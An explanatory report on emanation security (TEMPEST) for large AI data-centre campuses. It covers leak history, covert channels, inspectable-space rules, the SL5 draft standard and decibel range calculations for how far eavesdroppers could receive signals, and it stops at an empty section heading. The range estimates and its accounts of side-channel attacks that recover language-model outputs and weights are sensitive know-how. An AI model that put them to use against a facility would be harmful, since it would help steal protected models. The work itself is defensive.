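# Controlled perimeters and receiver exclusion zones around large AI campuses

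## Why distance might protect an AI campus from eavesdropping

A receiver exclusion zone is an area around computing equipment where the operator allows nothing that could record the signals the equipment gives off. Every working computer emits radio waves, magnetic fields, heat and sound, and some of these emissions vary with the data inside the machine. A spy who records them with a sensitive receiver, from close enough and for long enough, may be able to reconstruct the data. Governments have guarded against this since the 1940s. The US and NATO use the name TEMPEST for both the study of such leaks and protection against them.

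Companies are now building rural AI campuses that draw a gigawatt or more of electricity. Enclosing that much equipment in metal would be a very large job, and the campuses often stand on open land. An operator might therefore hope that a large enough area of firmly controlled land could protect against eavesdropping instead.

### How a computer leaks

When a circuit switches, its current changes, which produces an electromagnetic field. Wires, circuit boards and power cables act as unintended antennas. The pattern of switching depends on the computation, so the field does too. In *Side Channels*, a chapter of a security textbook, Ross Anderson recalls that a radio tuned to the clock frequency of an IBM 1401 computer in Glasgow in 1972 gave a loud whistle that varied with the data. Some people used the sound to debug their programs.

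The US military learned of the problem during the Second World War. *TEMPEST*, a formerly secret history from the US National Security Agency (NSA), describes how a researcher at Bell's laboratory noticed a spike on a distant oscilloscope each time a cipher machine stepped. The plain text of the message could be read from the spikes. Army officers doubted that anyone could exploit this outside a laboratory, so Bell put engineers in a building in New York, about 80 feet across the street from an army cipher centre. They recorded signals for about an hour, and three or four hours later they had recovered roughly 75% of the plain text.

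Range depends heavily on the signal's route. According to the same history, radio leakage could be picked up at half a mile or more in some cases, and leakage along power lines, telephone lines or water pipes at a mile or more. Sound is much easier to stop. A sheet of paper between a keyboard and a microphone was usually enough to spoil the recording, although large dish-shaped receivers worked at hundreds of feet with an unobstructed path to the machine. Published distances for AI hardware are short so far. In *Kraken*, Horvath, Shumailov and colleagues (2026) detected leakage through glass, 100 centimetres from a graphics processor running a language model.

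### Accidental and deliberate leaks

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary defines two kinds of leak. *Compromising emanations* are unintentional signals that would disclose information if someone intercepted and analysed them. A *covert channel* is an unintended or unauthorized channel through which "two cooperating entities" pass information in breach of a system's security policy. An emanation needs only a listener, while a covert channel also needs a sender inside, such as malware or a tampered component that makes the computer emit a signal carrying data.

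The Glasgow computer's hardware accidentally produced a whistle on the radio. One of Anderson's schoolmates then wrote a program whose timing deliberately made the machine play a tune over the radio. Both signals were harmless, but the program worked the way a covert channel does, except that it wasn't meant to leak information.

Researchers have built covert channels using most of the physical effects a computer produces. *SmartAttack* (2025), a paper on one such channel, lists electromagnetic, optical, magnetic, vibration and thermal versions. In its examples, the receiver is either a mobile phone near the computer or a second computer next to the first.

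An operator that relies on distance can measure accidental emanations from its own equipment before it buys the land, but it cannot measure a deliberate signal that an attacker has yet to design. A hidden sender can also pick out the most valuable secret and repeat it until the receiver has a clean copy, so a distance that is safe against accidental leaks may be too short against deliberate ones. But the attacker has to get the sender inside first. One way is through suppliers. The think tank IAPS warns in *Accelerating AI Data Center Security* of adversaries who tamper with cables, cooling or power systems before anyone installs them.

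### Decibels, attenuation, noise and shielding

Engineers express the strength of one signal relative to another in decibels (dB), a scale on which equal steps multiply. If the field strength falls from E₁ to E₂, the drop in decibels is

20 × log₁₀(E₁ / E₂).

When a signal drops by 20 dB, its field strength falls to a tenth and its power to a hundredth. Turning a stereo down from 100 watts to 1 watt, for example, lowers its output by 20 dB.

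Attenuation is the weakening of a signal by distance or material, as when a car radio loses a local station on the way out of town. In open space, well away from the source, field strength is inversely proportional to distance, so it drops by about 6 dB with each doubling of distance and 20 dB with each tenfold increase.

Extra distance and quieter equipment are therefore interchangeable, and the Dutch government once used this in a rule. In 2006 campaigners against electronic voting showed that they could eavesdrop on the country's main voting machine from several tens of metres away. The government then required machines to be 12 dB quieter than equipment rated safe at 20 metres. Twelve decibels is a factor of four in field strength, so, as Anderson explains, a listener 5 metres away should learn nothing from the new machines. Gaining another 20 dB through distance takes ten times the radius,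 and therefore a hundred times the land.

A leaked signal must stand out against the noise floor, the level of background signals and receiver noise. Open farmland tends to help an eavesdropper because it has fewer transmitters and machines than a city, but the campus adds noise of its own. In the early 1950s, US policy let a cipher station operate without a controlled zone if it ran at least ten teletypewriters at once, on the theory that the mixed signals would hide each message. An AI cluster can have hundreds of thousands of chips, but their signals may hide one another less well than ten unrelated messages did, because many of the chips work on the same model. Horvath and colleagues found something similar inside a single chip, using a probe placed against it. Parallel work added noise, but their attack became more efficient when they treated all the threads that share the same weights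 as one source.

Shielding uses metal enclosures and filters to weaken signals before they leave a rack, room or building. A metal lift is a crude shield, which is why phone calls can drop inside one.

### What a spy would want

The most valuable thing to steal is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. The research organization RAND (2024) focuses on them because they are the product of the computing, data and research that went into the model. To run the model, a thief who has the weights needs little more than its architecture (its structure before training) and enough computers. The weights of the largest models take up terabytes, and IAPS notes that nobody can memorize them or pass them on by word of mouth.

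Cryptographic keys are much smaller than model weights. At one bit per second, a common 256-bit key would leak in about four minutes, while a terabyte of weights would take about 250,000 years. A spy who already has an encrypted copy of the weights may need only the key.

Facts about the models and the work lie in between. RAND notes that an engineer could memorize a model's architecture and leave with it. The draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) also lists research, software and model outputs among the things AI companies should protect, since a rival could use the outputs to imitate the model. There is some evidence that this kind of information leaks physically. In *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Edge LLMs*, Alhalawani, Acar and colleagues (2026) recorded the emissions of a Raspberry Pi, a small hobbyist computer, while it ran a language model.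 They identified with 97.2% accuracy which of 50 sensitive words the model had produced, and they recovered the gist of users' prompts. Their probe sat directly against the circuit board, so the experiment did not test how far away the emissions could be picked up.

Shah and Feldman (2026) point out in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies* that data centres increasingly hold model weights that foreign adversaries want. Foreign spies are targeting leading US AI companies more often and more aggressively, according to a New York Times investigation reported by IANS in *US AI firms face growing spy threat* (2026). The suspects include China, Russia and Persian Gulf states, along with corporate competitors.

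### Why an air gap changes the picture

Most spies have easier methods than radio reception. Anderson writes that NATO governments spent billions of dollars a year on shielding from the 1960s, and that after the Cold War people began to realize that usually nobody had been listening. The exceptions were valuable targets that an opponent could get very close to, such as embassies. Documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the US used this kind of collection mainly against diplomatic missions to the United Nations in New York. Even there, it targeted only the handful of countries whose computers it could not infect with malware.

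That last detail is the reason to take physical leaks seriously at an air-gapped site, meaning one with no outside network connection. An outsider who cannot take the easier route of a network may turn to the machines' emanations. Malware that arrives in a tampered part cannot send what it finds over an outside network, so it needs a covert channel or a person to carry the data. The draft from Thiergart and colleagues calls for air-gapping the networks on which companies develop and train their most sensitive models, and for radio shielding. At a campus that serves customers over the internet, a thief would probably try the network first.

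Experts disagree about how seriously to take the threat. RAND interviewed 32 experts and included leaked emanations among 38 ways to steal model weights. It singled out side-channel attacks, the broader category that includes emanations, as one of two topics on which the experts' opinions were especially divided.

People can also carry devices in. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced a charge against an OpenAI employee. The engineer has not been convicted, and a judge has set the trial for 20 January, according to *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (Constantin, 2026). The alleged device was an ordinary sound recorder in a meeting room, so farmland around the campus would not have kept it out.

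### A gigawatt campus

A gigawatt is roughly the output of one large nuclear reactor. A campus that draws this much power has several data halls, which are long buildings full of racks of chips, with cooling equipment beside them or on the roof. High-voltage lines run to a substation that steps the voltage down, and some campuses also have their own power plant, often gas-fired. Roads carry staff, deliveries and construction crews, who may still be building the last halls when the first ones are running. A fence surrounds the site, which often covers hundreds of acres or more. The land just outside the fence is typically a public road, followed by farmland owned by someone else.

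The distance that matters is from the outermost rack to the nearest spot where a stranger can stand or fly a drone. It can be far shorter than the size of the campus suggests. Cables and pipes also cross the fence, and a signal that gets onto a power line fades much less than one spreading through open air. Extra land does little to weaken that signal, so even a very large site would need filters on its cables.

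### The case for distance

Distance has been used instead of shielding almost from the beginning. After the New York demonstration, Bell built a shielded and filtered version of its cipher machine. Bell had to encase nearly the whole machine to contain the signals, which made it hard to cool, maintain and operate. The army rejected it and advised commanders to control a zone about 100 feet across instead. Shielding a data hall raises the same problems, because the hall turns nearly all its electricity into heat and needs openings for air, pipes and people.

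Western governments now sort equipment and locations into TEMPEST zones based on the distance at which emanations stop being exploitable. They can then put the most sensitive machines furthest from the perimeter and shield only where necessary. According to Anderson, this has greatly reduced the cost of protection.

For an AI campus, the argument runs as follows:

1. Beyond a certain distance, the exclusion radius, no receiver can recover anything of value.
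2. The operator controls the ground and the air out to that distance.
3. If someone brings a receiver inside that distance, the operator will find it before it has collected enough.

Therefore distance can replace some or all of the shielding.

The next sections test each premise. The premises cannot be settled separately, because a longer radius makes the first easier to meet but the other two harder, since the operator has more land to control and more ground to search. Distance's value also depends heavily on dwell time, which is how long a receiver can stay in range and collect. Dwell time varies enormously with the receiver platform, meaning whatever carries or houses the receiver, such as a parked van, a drone, a neighbour's barn or a box in a hedge. Guards may have months to find a hidden receiver if the spy wants model weights, but only minutes if a key is enough.

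The NSA history *TEMPEST* opens with an episode from Japan in 1962 that bears on all three premises. A US officer was making a routine inspection of the 200-foot zone around a small cipher centre. *TEMPEST* calls the 200-foot figure "quite arbitrary". Officials chose it because it was the largest zone they thought most stations could maintain, and nobody had hard evidence that interception became impractical beyond it. A hospital controlled by the Japanese government stood inside the zone, perhaps 100 feet away across the street. The officer spotted a concealed antenna under the eaves of the hospital's carport, with wires leading through the wall. The roof held many television antennas facing Tokyo, and one that pointed straight at the cipher centre. Counter-intelligence staff tried to watch the carport that night, but the next day they found that the hidden antenna was gone.

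## What counts as controlled space

The US officer in Japan could see the hospital's carport from outside, but that did not give the officer the right to search it. The US term for protected ground is *inspectable space*.

Controlled space is what NIST's glossary calls *inspectable space*, the three-dimensional space around sensitive equipment where either "TEMPEST exploitation is not considered practical" or someone has "legal authority to identify and remove" such exploitation. A courtyard full of hiding places counts if guards have the right to search it. A neighbour's bare hillside may also count if nobody could set up a receiver there without attracting attention.

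### When interception is impractical

The wording leaves "practical" undefined. The US Air Force's *Emission Security Countermeasures Reviews* (2001), a manual for the staff who decided what protection each base needed, explains an almost identical definition phrase by phrase. The manual is now mainly of historical interest, but few public documents are this detailed.

The Air Force told its assessors to imagine that they managed spies and had one highly trained technician, with three to five years of experience, and an expensive set of receivers and recorders. It thought they would be extremely unlikely to risk both on a US military base. "Not practical" therefore meant mainly that a spy would be too afraid of getting caught, even if the signal was strong enough to use. Inspectable space marks the area where the risk of discovery should deter an attack, and the Air Force said outright that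 it is not meant to prevent one. By this logic, assessors could sometimes include exposed places outside the base.

The argument is weaker for an AI campus. A spy service that leaves a small recorder in a hedge risks losing only the recorder, not a technician. The Air Force also acknowledged that an intelligence manager might take the gamble if the information was vital and there was no other way to get it. An air-gapped campus that holds a leading model's weights comes close to meeting both conditions. The Air Force also expected a base's many other countermeasures to force a spy to come very close. An operator who buys land instead of installing shielding can't rely on that expectation.

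### When the defender has the right to search

For bases inside the United States, the US Air Force assumed it had legal authority, since the government can remove a receiver from its own land. Bases abroad were harder, because some host countries kept US staff out of certain areas or wanted notice before a visit. The Air Force counted an area as inspectable space only if US staff could get in with less than an hour's notice. The manual gives no reason for the one-hour limit, but a long wait would give someone time to take a receiver away, as when the antenna in Japan disappeared overnight.

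NIST's definition requires authority to identify *and* remove a receiver, while the Air Force's requires authority to identify *or* remove one. An operator with a camera pointed at a neighbour's barn might identify a receiver on the roof, but would need the neighbour or the police to take it down. NIST's stricter wording is safer for a private company, whose authority comes from ownership, leases and contracts and mostly ends at the property line.

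Under either wording, the right to search a space is enough to make it inspectable, even if no one searches it. Inspectable status can therefore help show that an operator controls the ground, but it does not show that its guards would find a receiver in time.

A fence is neither necessary nor sufficient for space to count as controlled. An unfenced field in full view of the guards may count, but a fenced compound in the middle of the campus does not count on legal grounds if it belongs to another company that requires a day's notice before opening the gate.

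### Boundaries that are easy to confuse

Two other terms come from the US Department of Defense's *RED/BLACK Engineering-Installation Guidelines* (1987), a handbook on building facilities that process secrets. "Red" equipment handles unencrypted secrets, and "black" equipment handles everything else.

The *equipment radiation TEMPEST zone* is all the space in which a hostile listener could successfully eavesdrop on the equipment. Its size depends on how strongly the equipment leaks signals, and its outer edge is the exclusion radius. *Controlled space* is the space around a facility where outsiders are escorted, constantly watched, or unable to move about freely. A visitors' car park with round-the-clock camera coverage is controlled space, but it is inspectable space only if guards may also search the cars or if the cameras would deter a spy.

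The US Air Force stated that the goal of emission security is to contain emanations within the inspectable space. The equipment's radiation zone therefore has to fit inside the inspectable space on every side. The controlled space may be too small to contain it. *RED/BLACK Installation Guidance* (1995), from the government committee NSTISSC, advises against fitting telephone-line filters at the edge of the controlled space, because the equipment's zone may extend beyond that edge and a line could pick up the signals again after passing its filter.

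An ordinary security perimeter is meant to stop people from reaching the building, but an eavesdropper doesn't need to reach it. Suppose a data hall leaks usable signals out to 120 metres and has a secure fence 30 metres from its wall. A receiver would still work in the 90-metre band outside the fence, where the guards may have no right to go.

Controlled space also extends "up and down as well as around", as the Air Force put it. In an office block, this means considering the neighbours on the floors above and below. At a rural campus, it mostly means considering the air, since a fence cannot keep out drones.

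### The zone system

The first US security zones used one distance for every machine. In the early 1950s, a new policy called for 200 feet in every direction. The resulting zone was 400 feet across and covered roughly three acres, sixteen times the area of the army's wartime zone, and some stations could not control that much ground. Stations that did not mask their signals could get a waiver for operational necessity, according to *TEMPEST*. Stations that intercepted foreign signals were subject to the policy and "conformed as best" they could.

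The zone system rates equipment by how close a listener can be without learning anything from it, because a fixed distance is wasteful for a quiet machine and may be too short for a noisy one. In *Side Channels*, Anderson describes four ratings. Zone 0 equipment should leak nothing to a listener one metre away, even one in the next room behind a flimsy plasterboard wall. The distance is 20 metres for Zone 1, 120 metres for Zone 2 and 1,200 metres for Zone 3.

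American documents label the zones with letters and use slightly different distances. NSTISSC and the Air Force both divided sites at 20 and 100 metres, and neither had an equivalent of the 1,200-metre zone.

| Distance at which the equipment should be safe | Zone in *Side Channels* | Equipment zone used by the US Air Force |
|---|---|---|
| 1 m | 0 | A |
| 20 m | 1 | B |
| 100 m | none | C |
| 120 m | 2 | none |
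| 1,200 m | 3 | none (Zone D is anything over 100 m) |

The Air Force manual is not entirely consistent about Zone A, which it extends to 3 metres in a table about radio transmitters. Zone D matters more here because it is open-ended. A machine in Zone D might be safe at 120 metres or leak for a kilometre, and the operator cannot tell which from the letter alone.

The exact limits behind the numbered zones are hard to check. Anderson writes that Germany published the technical details in 2007 and then withdrew them, perhaps because the Americans objected. The missing part was a set of curves showing how much a small antenna's signal weakens, in the worst case, between distances of 20, 120 and 1,200 metres. Anderson thinks any competent radio engineer could work out the rest.

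Anderson also reports that commercial equipment mostly tests as Zone 2, with some particularly noisy items in Zone 3. AI campuses use commercial equipment, so 120 metres is a reasonable first guess for the exclusion radius, though the noisier items could need 1,200 metres. But Anderson doesn't name the products tested. The ratings apply to single pieces of equipment, while a data hall may have thousands of racks. They also cover only accidental leaks, not covert channels.

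The US system also assigns buildings to zones. A site with less than 20 metres of inspectable space is Zone A, one with 20 to 100 metres is Zone B, and one with more than 100 metres is Zone C. Zone B equipment suits a Zone B or Zone C facility, but the Air Force warned that it could create serious hazards in a Zone A facility. Assessors put unrated equipment in Zone C. NSTISSC added that a site with less than 8 metres, or one that shares a wall with outsiders, might need extra precautions whatever its equipment.

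A solid building can make up for a lack of controlled land around it. The Air Force treated zones as 16 dB apart and credited a poured concrete floor on a steel pan with about 20 dB, enough to raise the facility by one zone in that direction. It credited brick or cinder block with only 4 dB, a quarter of a zone. These figures were rough, since its manual gives 20 dB for six inches of reinforced concrete but 12 dB for an eight-inch reinforced concrete wall.

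It is better to measure the building. In the method NSTISSC described, engineers test how much the structure weakens radio signals in four bands between 10 and 1,000 megahertz. They compare the results with a reference measurement between two antennas 20 metres apart in an open field. That range is too narrow for a data hall, because current AI chips have clock speeds above 1,000 megahertz and much of the electrical noise from power supplies is below 10 megahertz. A hall could earn a good rating from these tests and still leak signals at untested frequencies.

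### How an assessor determines the space

On an Air Force base, the local information security office drew the boundary of controlled space on a map. The US Air Force told the office to weigh how much a spy would risk and whether the government had access to the ground. Staff looked at the number of guards, their hours and patrols, the warning signs, the control of parking beside the building, and who had authority to search or remove people. Secrets with long-term value called for more caution than secrets that would soon expire. Model weights probably call for more caution too, since they can stay useful for months or years.

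The map then went to a Certified TEMPEST Technical Authority, a specially trained government employee, who checked it against national rules. If the space later grew or shrank, the office had to repeat its reviews of all the information systems inside. This would be a nuisance at an AI campus under construction, where the boundary might move whenever the operator leased out a plot or took one back.

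The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies, has a form called the *SCIF TEMPEST Checklist* for facilities that handle intelligence secrets. A company that has sole control of a campus and guards it 24 hours a day enters the distance from the building to the nearest boundary, as well as the distances to the north, south, east and west. A facility outside such a controlled area reports the distance to the closest limit of its inspectable space.

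The form also requires the applicant to mark any area within 100 metres that foreign nationals occupy or a foreign company controls, if the facility's staff cannot readily enter it. In a shared building, the applicant names the occupants of the floors above and below. Other questions cover the cables, pipes and air ducts that leave the facility, and whether its power comes from a foreign supplier or a generator under US control.

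An AI operator could usefully fill in most of this form for each data hall. The distance to the nearest boundary matters most, because measurements in the four compass directions can miss a road that cuts across a corner of the site. But the question about neighbours only covers the first 100 metres, which is too short for Zone 3 equipment. The form would miss a foreign company's farm 500 metres away, well within range of a machine whose emissions can be picked up at 1,200 metres.

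### What the SL5 draft requires

Unlike these procedures, the SL5 draft of March 2026 was written for AI companies, specifically those that want to protect their models against the most capable foreign states. Thiergart and colleagues call the areas that hold or can reach the protected material Red Zones. Their draft requires radio shielding around each Red Zone and dedicated equipment to clean up the power supply, so that nobody can infer the activity inside from the power line. It bans wireless devices and any windows that safety codes don't require. Required windows must have radio and optical shielding. Racks that run the protected models need their own shielded enclosures, built to an NSA specification.

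The draft also describes perimeter fences and controlled areas around the Red Zones as layers that give guards more chances to notice an intruder. It does not propose using land in place of shielding.

It leaves open which TEMPEST zone applies to Red Zones, so it gives no distance that an operator could compare with its site plan. It also leaves open whether shielded racks must meet the full NSA specification or a reduced one. These questions are connected because a hall with 120 metres of inspectable space on every side can tolerate stronger leaks than one beside a public road, so it may need less shielding around its racks. Nobody can say how much less until someone measures the racks and chooses a zone.

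Under the government system, someone who works for the government checks the map. The draft would let a company's own chief security officer or site security manager certify the facility, and Thiergart and colleagues ask whether this would provide meaningful assurance. A company that has already bought the land has a reason to draw the boundary generously.

### Woodland, substations, yards and roads

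Suppose an operator owns a wood inside its fence, between a data hall and the road. The wood is controlled space because the fence keeps strangers out, and inspectable space because guards can search it at any time and remove what they find. Yet it may be the best hiding place on the site. A bare field outside the fence could be safer, though it counts only if the assessor believes that exposure would deter a spy. Before relying on the wood, the operator should know how often guards search it, how long a thorough search takes, and how much a receiver could collect between searches.

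A substation is harder to classify because the electricity utility may own it even if it stands inside the campus fence, and high voltage is a good reason to keep other people out. Under the one-hour rule, the substation can count as inspectable space if the utility will send someone to let the guards in within an hour, day or night. If the utility wants a day's notice, the inspectable space on that side stops at the substation's fence, unless the site is so exposed that a spy would stay away.

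The definition of controlled space also affects whether the power supply needs filters. NSTISSC considered them unnecessary if the facility's transformer stood within the inspectable space and drew an average load of at least 100 kilovolt-amperes. A gigawatt campus draws about ten thousand times that much, so on paper the exemption depends only on where the transformer is and who can search around it. An operator might qualify by counting the smaller transformers beside each hall, if it owns them. Relying on the exemption would be unwise, because NSTISSC wrote the rule in 1995 for much smaller loads and the SL5 draft requires power conditioning anyway.

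The US Department of Defense wanted the generator inside the controlled space but conceded that this was seldom possible. Some AI campuses can now do this because they have their own gas plants. If another company runs the plant, the campus operator needs the same access rights there as at the substation.

Leasing land to a contractor for a yard can weaken the operator's control over it. The operator still owns the land, but the tenant may have the right to keep the landlord out, and the containers and vehicles belong to the contractor or its workers. For the yard to count as controlled space on legal grounds, the lease should let guards enter without notice, open locked containers and remove equipment. The risk of exposure is unlikely to deter a spy there, because a building site is full of strangers, temporary cabins and electrical gear, and one more box would hardly stand out. If a foreign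 company runs the yard and guards cannot readily get in, it is also the kind of neighbour that the ODNI form is meant to reveal.

An operator usually has no authority to search people on a public right of way, such as a county road or a footpath. US nuclear plants face a similar problem where public roads cross their exclusion areas. An assessor might still count an empty road through open fields as inspectable space if collection would take long enough for a parked van to attract attention, such as a week. The cautious choice is to end the inspectable space at the edge of the road, because a few minutes of collection may be enough and traffic on a road is normal. If the road passes 60 metres from a data hall, the hall then has only 60 metres of inspectable space in that direction, even if the operator owns every field for a kilometre beyond the road.

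## How to calculate the distance needed

Sixty metres of inspectable space protects a data hall only if the exclusion radius is shorter than 60 metres. The zone ratings give a rough idea of that radius, but the exact limits they are based on are secret. An operator can still estimate the radius from public figures by adding up the signal's gains and losses between the machine and the receiver.

*Security Limits for Compromising Emanations* (2005), by the Cambridge computer scientist Markus Kuhn, gives a public model for this calculation. Kuhn wanted an open standard that civilian companies could use in place of the secret military ones.

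### The steps of the calculation

In decibels, the sum is:

signal-to-noise ratio = emission level − building attenuation − distance loss + antenna gain + averaging gain − background noise − receiver noise

The emission level is the field strength measured close to the machine, in decibels above one microvolt per metre (dBµV/m). Antenna gain is the boost from pointing a directional antenna at the target. Averaging gain comes from averaging recordings of a repeating signal. The signal is the same in each repetition but the noise differs, so doubling the number of repetitions improves the signal-to-noise ratio by 3 dB. Receiver noise comes from the receiver's own circuits. At a ratio of 0 dB, the signal and the noise are equally strong.

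Kuhn started from a distance of 30 metres and calculated how much a computer display could emit before someone that far away could read it. Securing 30 metres seemed feasible at a quiet rural site. The signal is 30 dB weaker at that distance than in a test at 1 metre. Measured building attenuation at 30 to 300 megahertz (MHz) mostly ranges from 5 to 45 dB, and Kuhn used 5 dB so that the standard would also protect people in buildings that block little of the signal. Kuhn assumed that the eavesdropper would gain 16 dB from an antenna small enough to fit behind a window or in a vehicle and 15 dB from averaging 32 repetitions, with 10 dB of receiver noise. Background noise at a quiet site was 27 dBµV/m across the receiver's 50 MHz bandwidth.

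Readable text needs a ratio of at least 10 dB, so a limit of 0 dB leaves some margin. The highest safe emission at 1 metre is then

0 + 30 + 5 + 27 + 10 − 16 − 15 = 41 dBµV/m.

Civil emission limits are about 61 dB laxer than this. Regulators wrote them to stop computers from interfering with radio and television reception, and an eavesdropper can use a far weaker signal than a television viewer needs. In free space, a signal 61 dB stronger can be received about a thousand times farther away. Kuhn concluded that legal equipment could emit pulses that someone might receive kilometres away under ideal conditions.

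### How signals weaken with distance

The rule that signal strength falls by 20 dB for each tenfold increase in distance holds only well away from the source. US regulators use it to convert measurements from one distance to another at 30 MHz and above, according to *Measurement standards* in the eCFR, the online edition of US federal regulations.

Close to a loop of current, most of the magnetic field's energy stays around the loop instead of travelling away. The field there drops by about 60 dB with each tenfold increase in distance, to a thousandth of its strength. The boundary between this near field and the far field lies at about the wavelength (λ) divided by 2π:

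λ / 2π ≈ 48 metres ÷ frequency in MHz

The table shows how much a magnetic field weakens between 10 metres and the distances for Zones 2 and 3. It treats the boundary as sharp, though the change is gradual.

| Frequency | Boundary | Loss from 10 m to 120 m | Loss from 10 m to 1,200 m |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 MHz | 0.5 m | 22 dB | 42 dB |
| 1 MHz | 48 m | 49 dB | 69 dB |
| 10 kHz | 4.8 km | 65 dB | 125 dB |

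The far field begins within about 5 centimetres of the source at the clock speeds of AI chips, but almost half a kilometre away for power-supply noise at 100 kHz.

*Sharing Between Inductive Systems and Radiocommunication Systems* (1997), a report by the European telecoms regulators' body CEPT, found that measurements from four organisations agreed well with the 60 dB rule. In the near field, extra power adds little range. The report calculated that a transmitter 30 dB stronger would cause interference out to about 100 metres instead of 30. In the far field, the same 30 dB would multiply the range by 32. Distance therefore works best against some of the signals that are hardest to shield, since low-frequency magnetic fields pass easily through walls and many other objects.

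The 60 dB rule holds only at distances much larger than the loop, and a power circuit with widely spaced conductors could form a loop tens of metres across. CEPT also found that nearby metalwork, mains cables and telephone cables can pick up the signal and carry it a long way, with much less weakening than the rule predicts.

The ground also reflects part of the signal, so a receiver gets one wave directly and another off the ground. Where the two are in step, the field can double, a gain of 6 dB. When the machine and the receiver are both near the ground and far apart, the waves largely cancel, and the field drops by about 40 dB for each tenfold increase in distance. A standard estimate of the distance at which this faster loss begins is 4π × h₁ × h₂ / λ, where h₁ and h₂ are the heights of the machine and the receiver above flat ground and λ is the wavelength.

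A raised receiver avoids much of this loss. CEPT's *Propagation Model and Interference Range Calculation for Inductive Systems* (1999) uses the 20 dB rule for elevated or airborne receivers, and adds 3 dB because the ground reflects energy upwards. In its example, at about 5 MHz, the signal 1 kilometre away is 12.5 dB stronger for a raised receiver than for one at ground level.

Hills, woods and buildings weaken signals further, but only for receivers behind them. *Height-Dependent Spectrum Activity Measurements and Modeling* (2026) modelled FM radio signals and treated receivers above 50 metres as having a clear path and lower ones as obstructed. A spy can choose a hilltop with a clear path, so an operator should include an obstacle in the calculation only if it blocks every place where a receiver could go.

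### How quiet the countryside is

The usual reference for background noise is *Radio noise* (2021) from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency. Its typical level for rural areas is about 10 dB below a city's. *Gap Analysis of Ambient Electromagnetic Noise Measurements* (2024) puts the difference at 24 dB for "quiet rural" places, which have few or no machines nearby. In free space, 10 dB less noise triples a receiver's range, and 24 dB less multiplies it by 16.

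The full 24 dB applies only at fairly low frequencies. At higher frequencies, radio noise from the Milky Way sets a minimum even at the most remote sites. By the ITU's formulas, that minimum is about 15 dB below a city's noise at 100 MHz. Kuhn notes that above about 200 MHz, thermal noise in the antenna becomes the limit at quiet sites. A rural eavesdropper therefore probably has little advantage over an urban one at the frequencies of AI chips.

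These figures leave out broadcasters, phones and other transmitters, which also cause less interference in rural areas. *Temporal variability in low-frequency radio interference* (2025) found interference in 99.9% of the channels at a city site in Malaysia and 46% at a rural one.

The ITU's noise levels also come from a limited set of measurements made between 1950 and 1970, according to *Gap Analysis of Ambient Electromagnetic Noise Measurements*, and ITU (2024) kept the same values in a later version. People now own far more electronic devices, but regulators limit what each device may emit, and it isn't clear which effect is larger. *Man–made noise power measurements at VHF and UHF frequencies* (Achatz and Dalke, 2001) reported less noise in residential areas near 137 MHz than models from the 1970s had predicted. But *NRSC Studies RF Noise on Various Roadway Types* (Alexander) describes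 a US survey of AM radio along roads, which found that supposedly quiet places were often noisy. The main sources were power lines, traffic and electrical equipment, and a gigawatt campus adds a lot of each.

Newer data are still too limited to settle the matter. The ITU has collected 90,205 outdoor measurements, but about 80% are from Japan, and the American ones come from two places near Boulder, Colorado. An operator should therefore measure the noise at its own site at quiet times. In rural areas, the ITU expects noise to be at least 4.6 dB below its typical level for a tenth of the time.

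### A worked example

Suppose a server emits exactly as much at 100 MHz as US law permits. For Class A equipment, the class for commercial and industrial use, eCFR's *Radiated emission limits* gives a maximum of 150 microvolts per metre at a distance of 10 metres, or about 44 dBµV/m. The example makes these assumptions:

- All of the emission carries useful data. The TEMPEST engineer Bruce Gabrielson, in *Assessing the Need for Shielding at Secure Data Processing Facilities*, suggests the same worst case.
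- The receiver takes in 120 kHz of spectrum, the usual bandwidth for civil tests at this frequency, and the test's reading is equivalent to an ordinary measure of signal strength.
- The signal loses 20 dB per tenfold distance, with no effect from the ground or terrain.
- The building provides either no attenuation or 20 dB.
- The eavesdropper has the antenna, receiver and 32 repetitions from Kuhn's calculation, a net gain of 21 dB.
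- The site is about as quiet as any can be at 100 MHz, with background noise of 1 dBµV/m.
- The data is safe if the signal-to-noise ratio is 0 dB or lower.

| Step (in dB) | 120 m, no building attenuation | 120 m, 20 dB building | 1,200 m, no building attenuation | 1,200 m, 20 dB building |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emission level at 10 m | 44 | 44 | 44 | 44 |
| Distance loss | −22 | −22 | −42 | −42 |
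| Building attenuation | 0 | −20 | 0 | −20 |
| Eavesdropper's net gain | +21 | +21 | +21 | +21 |
| Background noise | −1 | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| **Signal-to-noise ratio** | **42** | **22** | **22** | **2** |

The server fails in all four cases, but only narrowly at 1,200 metres with the building. The ratio would fall to 0 dB at about 15 kilometres without the building and 1.5 kilometres with it.

These distances are sensitive to small changes in the assumptions. Typical rural noise, about 6 dB higher, would halve them. If the signal never repeated, the eavesdropper would lose the averaging gain, and the distances would shrink to about 2.7 kilometres and 270 metres. The ground has an even larger effect. With the server and the receiver both 2 metres above flat ground, the faster loss begins about 17 metres away, and the distances drop to roughly 500 and 160 metres. If the eavesdropper raises the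 receiver to 20 metres, the longer distance increases from 500 metres to about 1.6 kilometres.

The example could understate the distance needed because it assumes a receiver bandwidth of 120 kHz. Digital circuits emit short pulses that spread over a wide range of frequencies, so a receiver with a wider bandwidth can gain more signal than noise. Using Kuhn's 50 MHz bandwidth could improve the signal-to-noise ratio by up to 26 dB, enough to multiply the free-space range by 20.

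Real leaks are usually much weaker than the law allows. In demonstrations that produced readable text, the displays radiated peak powers of 10 to 240 nanowatts, while the civil limit for home equipment allows about half a milliwatt over the same bandwidth. Kuhn's proposed limit of 0.3 nanowatts protects against receivers at least 30 metres away. Since free-space range grows with the square root of power, those displays would need an exclusion radius of about 170 to 850 metres. This fits reasonably well with Anderson's report that most commercial equipment belongs in Zone 2 and some in Zone 3. AI servers may differ from displays, which repeat their images many times a second, although a server also reuses the same weights for each word it generates.

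The operator can't take the 20 dB of building attenuation for granted either. Gabrielson reports that brick, block and plain concrete walls do almost nothing below 300 MHz and usually provide less than 5 dB above it. Steel bars help if their spacing is small compared with the wavelength. The formula is

attenuation = 20 × log₁₀(c / 2df),

where c is the speed of light, d is the spacing and f is the frequency. Well-connected bars 15 centimetres apart would provide 20 dB at 100 MHz but nothing at 1,000 MHz, so they would not stop signals at an AI chip's clock speed. An air vent 1.5 metres long would let even the 100 MHz signal straight through.

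### How the radius depends on the secret

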